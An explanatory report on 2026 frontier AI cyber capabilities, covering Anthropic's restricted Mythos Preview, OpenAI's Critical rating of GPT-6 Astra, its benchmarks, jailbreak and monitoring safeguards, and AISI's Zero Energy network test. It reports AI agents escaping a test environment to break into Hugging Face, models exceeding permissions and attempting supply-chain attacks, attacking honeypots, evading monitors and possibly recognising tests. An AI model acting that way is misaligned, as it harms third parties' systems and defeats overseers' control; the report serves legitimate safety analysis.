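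Sceptics answer that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is excellent advertising. After their credits run out, partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Quinn argues in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the question is unsettled, since AISI could not show that the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos Preview reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and curl's maintainer saw no evidence that the model found flaws any better than earlier AI tools. The security company AISLE found that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

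These objections are strongest on the model's ability to find flaws, where Epoch AI also thinks it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was for the same money. They weaken the case for restriction less, because it rested largely on the model's ability to write exploits. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 got similar scores without causing a catastrophe. But Epoch AI notes that many comparisons used the earlier version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The public version of GPT-5.5 also declined to write exploits in OpenAI's own demonstration, so its uneventful launch doesn't show what an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have done.

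The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, calls the launch a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. Anthropic alone chose who could first use the model to search software for vulnerabilities. Its launch partners included some of the largest technology companies, as well as firms that sell security products. Open-source maintainers could apply for access, but the $4 million in donations was much less than the $100 million in credits.

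The partners seem to have used their time. According to Epoch AI, reports of serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase may be due more to higher spending on the search than to a better model. Large companies can also assign staff to write patches, which volunteer open-source maintainers often cannot do. In early November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched.

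By then the head start was nearly over. About six months after Glasswing began, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. The restriction gave defenders roughly half a year, and large companies were much better placed to use that time than the volunteers whose software they depend on.

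## GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical rating in cybersecurity

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its threshold for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model its highest rating. Two days later it released Astra to the public with stronger safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April even though it had no cyber threshold for the model to cross. Whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable depends on the quality of its evidence and safeguards, which are hard to judge from outside.

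### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release

The sequence began in July, when OpenAI had agents based on a different model working through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into real systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved and that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But this was an internal test, and OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

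OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. U.S. lawmakers introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" the same month, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Axios thought this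 might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on 18 August and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, although it had disclosed about three weeks earlier that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

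OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. The rating followed on 1 September, and the release came on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

### What the benchmarks measured

By September, OpenAI's old cyber tests were too easy to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaces them with harder ones, most of which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit. Most of the scores below come from the card, but the score on the fresh set comes from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

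| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 published flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser | 100% |
| ExploitBench, fresh set | Do the same with 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system | 42.4% |
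| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 finished programs operate, without their source code | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to what OpenAI uses in its internal systems | 10 of 22 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative result. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns partial credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. It gets five attempts at each flaw, and taking full control in any one of them earns full marks. If every flaw were equally hard, a model that took full control in 56% of attempts would have an even chance of a perfect score.

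OpenAI also found signs of contamination, meaning that some of the answers were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. To avoid this problem, OpenAI built the fresh set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff.

noze treats the gap between 100% and 39.0% as the measure of how little the perfect score means. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, however. OpenAI describes the fresh result as a rate of achieving full control, and 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number, so it is probably an average over repeated attempts. A model with a 39% chance per attempt would exploit about 92% of the flaws if it had five independent attempts at each and all were equally hard. Real flaws vary in difficulty, and extra attempts help least with the hardest ones, so contamination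 probably explains part of the gap too. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted there, which it could not have memorised.

Both versions of ExploitBench measure what Astra can do under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted defenders, where the model refuses fewer requests. Astra would have done much less for an ordinary user.

SRE-Bench matters to companies that rely on keeping their source code secret. Given four attempts at each program, Astra solved almost all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, solved 68.7% and used about four times as much text. The programs came from 19 private projects, so neither model could have seen them before.

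On Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol broke one target and Astra broke ten, a difference too large to be due to chance. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, the software that executes a program's code. OpenAI says its security does not depend on any of these components because further layers of containment surround them. But the result shows that a model can now get through some first layers of containment, which is directly relevant to what happened in July.

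### Tests on real software

Most of these benchmarks start from known flaws, but the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in products people use. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on real targets in a laboratory, including a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI has not named the targets because some of their flaws may still be unpatched.

Security researchers usually steer a model as it works by pointing it to promising parts of the program, suggesting ideas and stopping it from spending days on dead ends. In this test, OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra only for safety and to confirm its results, and could not suggest ideas or influence its direction. Astra received a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and a few standard tools. It could also use the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

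In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days and build an exploit that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI's post announcing the rating says this exploit chained several flaws together, while the system card mentions only one flaw in the final exploit.

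Irregular tested Astra separately on its FrontierCyber suite, which uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws and sets goals that testers can verify were met. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, far more than the 34 GPT-5.6 Sol solved but still fewer than half.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
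| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are only a rough guide. They are Irregular's predictions, and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The score of zero on the seven Elite challenges is also less conclusive than it seems, since a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each one would still fail them all about 6% of the time.

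The flaws Astra found on FrontierCyber varied widely in severity. One, in the latest release of a popular open-source database, let an attacker with network access to the database run commands on its server. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. A third was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

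On long attack scenarios, Astra averaged a 59% success rate, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Evading detection was the only skill that barely changed, at 52% compared with 51%. Irregular concluded that misuse of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### Whether Astra fits the definition of Critical

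OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met for a Critical rating, but most of its evidence concerns the first, which is finding and exploiting zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.

Astra built working exploits for previously unknown flaws with almost no human intervention. The request to move on to the official version of the browser gave it a new goal but no hint about how to reach it.

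The word "many" is harder to justify. OpenAI's evidence is deep, but it describes successes against only two well-defended products. Irregular's evidence is shallower and covers dozens of challenges across a much wider range of products, but these were not fully hardened. Neither set of evidence meets the wording by itself. The case for the rating rests on an inference that seems sound. A browser and an operating system core are among the most heavily tested software in the world, so a model that can break into them can probably break into many less carefully defended systems.

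OpenAI reports that Astra fully compromised a hardened browser, while Irregular saw nothing comparable. The two may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI also gave Astra 41 hours on the browser and dozens of parallel copies, and a test with fewer resources could easily have missed the same ability. The two results are therefore compatible, but the strongest evidence for the rating comes from OpenAI's own staff and concerns products that outsiders cannot identify.

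The term "critical systems" arguably covers browsers and operating systems, since power stations and banks run them. But OpenAI's worst-case scenarios for Astra include disrupting industrial equipment and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system, and neither of the two targets OpenAI described was specific to those industries.

In its announcement, OpenAI paraphrased the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". Astra fits that description better than it fits the original threshold, which requires the systems to be critical and allows no human intervention. The comparison with the previous model also supports the rating. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High because it could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish without help. Astra could carry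 out such attacks without help, at least on the targets OpenAI chose.

The rating was therefore reasonable, though the public evidence did not fully establish it. When OpenAI gave its first High ratings, it said it was treating the models as High as a precaution. For Astra, it said instead that the model met the Critical threshold. Saying that it was treating Astra as Critical would have described the evidence more accurately, and the consequences would have been the same.

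### Whether OpenAI halted development

Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI greatly slowed its work on Astra but did not stop all of it. By 18 August, some of the model's training and testing had met the new security requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

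Whether OpenAI complied with the framework depends on when its duty to halt began. If the duty began with the formal rating on 1 September, it ended immediately, because OpenAI set out the required safeguards in the same post. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, 25 days passed before the safeguards were public, and OpenAI restarted its largest run during that period. The earlier date is more consistent with OpenAI's past practice, since it had repeatedly applied High safeguards to models when it could not rule out High.

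OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied with the framework. It restarted the run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and the framework requires it to specify safeguards but not to publish them. OpenAI complied if those internal requirements amounted to a Critical standard, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they did. The two-week pause does not settle the question either, because in September OpenAI attributed that pause to the Hugging Face incident.

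The published requirements are also very general. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself, and OpenAI calls for a very high standard of alignment. The requirements don't specify an acceptable failure rate or response time. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report has more detail, some of which the company withholds because attackers could use it.

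Still, the instruction led OpenAI to accept what it called great cost and delays to its research, while its rivals kept working.

### Safeguards against malicious users

OpenAI distinguishes two ways Astra could cause harm. A person could use it to attack someone, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody authorised. Refusing a request can stop a criminal, but it doesn't prevent an agent from breaking into a system during a legitimate task, so each risk needs its own protections.

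Most of OpenAI's new work on stopping malicious users went into improving the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests disguised to get past these refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement because, according to OpenAI, its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models. However, OpenAI generated half of those prompts with an attacking program it had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise attacks it had seen in training.

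An 8.5% failure rate would be far too high if refusals were the only protection, because an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations to catch attacks that users have split into steps. It can make Astra refuse most dual-use requests from accounts it considers risky.

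OpenAI hired four outside firms to look for jailbreaks. It told them which layer of the defences had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users don't learn. A jailbreak counted as serious only if it worked on a range of forbidden requests and left the model still good at writing exploits. None of the firms found one. In February, hired testers found six jailbreaks of GPT-5.3-Codex that worked on every request in their test, so the defences have probably improved, although the two tests used different criteria.

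OpenAI's own automated search was more successful, finding new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. One part of the search used computing power equivalent to about 23 years on a single A100, a standard AI chip. This suggests that an attacker would need a lot of computing power, unless they could search more efficiently than OpenAI's tools did. The tools also had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which gave them an advantage.

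OpenAI's bluntest safeguard was to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at launch. According to Android Central, the public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but would not create exploits. OpenAI admitted that these limits would hinder defenders more than it intended in the long run. Being too strict seems better than being too lenient for a few weeks after a Critical rating, because an overly strict block can be undone, unlike the release of an exploit.

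### Safeguards against the model's own actions

The Hugging Face incident made the second route hard to dismiss as hypothetical. In February OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but it did not make that argument for Astra. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted the saved versions of the model and tightened access to them.

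OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat what happened in July by adding honeypots to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. These were decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, when an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model proposed, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

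Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on internal work, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI took this as further evidence of better alignment.

The honeypot result needs the most caution, because it is the most striking figure and the one most closely related to an incident OpenAI wanted to avoid repeating. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to the incident and to Astra's training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test.

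Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests found Astra exceeding its permissions. In a supply chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. Mowshowitz, who reviewed both system cards, wrote that the first Astra "seemed pretty misaligned to me". These findings are consistent with OpenAI's comparison, since Astra could be better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol and still not be safe enough to use hacking tools unsupervised.

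OpenAI's second line of defence is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI extended the monitor from internal use to the public product, where it covers almost all work in which Astra uses tools. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. For some API requests, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the work. It also sometimes interrupts legitimate tasks, especially long ones, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitors when instructed to.

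OpenAI describes alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a backup, and says it wants future models to be so well aligned that they never set off the monitor. Until then, it is relying on two imperfect protections that could fail together, because a model inclined to break the rules might also be inclined to hide it.

### GPT-6.2 and the Zero Energy test

OpenAI published the system card for its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. Mowshowitz quotes its rating of Critical in cybersecurity for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol's rating may matter more, because it extends OpenAI's top rating beyond the company's most powerful model. In September, OpenAI had treated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, as High. Its successor was rated Critical eight weeks later.

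OpenAI found that the new versions of its models were worse at resisting some jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas to compensate. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly solved the problem. He credits OpenAI for reporting it plainly, but expects tests like these to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

The best outside evidence on the rating came on 1 December, when AISI published its results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can find and exploit a route through a network whose design security specialists have reviewed. AISI built a weak path into its earlier networks for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked on Zero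 Energy for five months with the security firm SpecterOps and followed many recommended defensive practices.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen on its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

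AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results mainly concern the threshold's second condition, that a model can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The September evidence had been weakest on this condition. It does not require "many" systems or "real-world" ones, so a realistic simulation can count towards it. The results also matched OpenAI's ratings, since the model rated High never succeeded and the two rated Critical always did.

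The task was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, so the models did not have to hide, and evasion was the skill on which Astra had shown almost no progress in Irregular's tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the setup also gave the model a head start. This weakens the claim that it beat a properly secured network, though real companies make configuration mistakes too. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is reliable on that network (a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this only about one time in twenty), but every run used the same network, so the results do not show how it would do on a different one.

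AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, and it tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from shortly before its release. AISI says the results therefore do not reflect what the models do with the safeguards on. Testing without safeguards is the right way to rate capability, but it does not show how much of that capability a determined attacker could extract from the public version. The only published evidence on that is the jailbreak results, which had just got worse.

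The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, treated the result as a warning about AI in general. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Patching that quickly will be impossible for much open-source software because its maintainers are so far behind on fixes.
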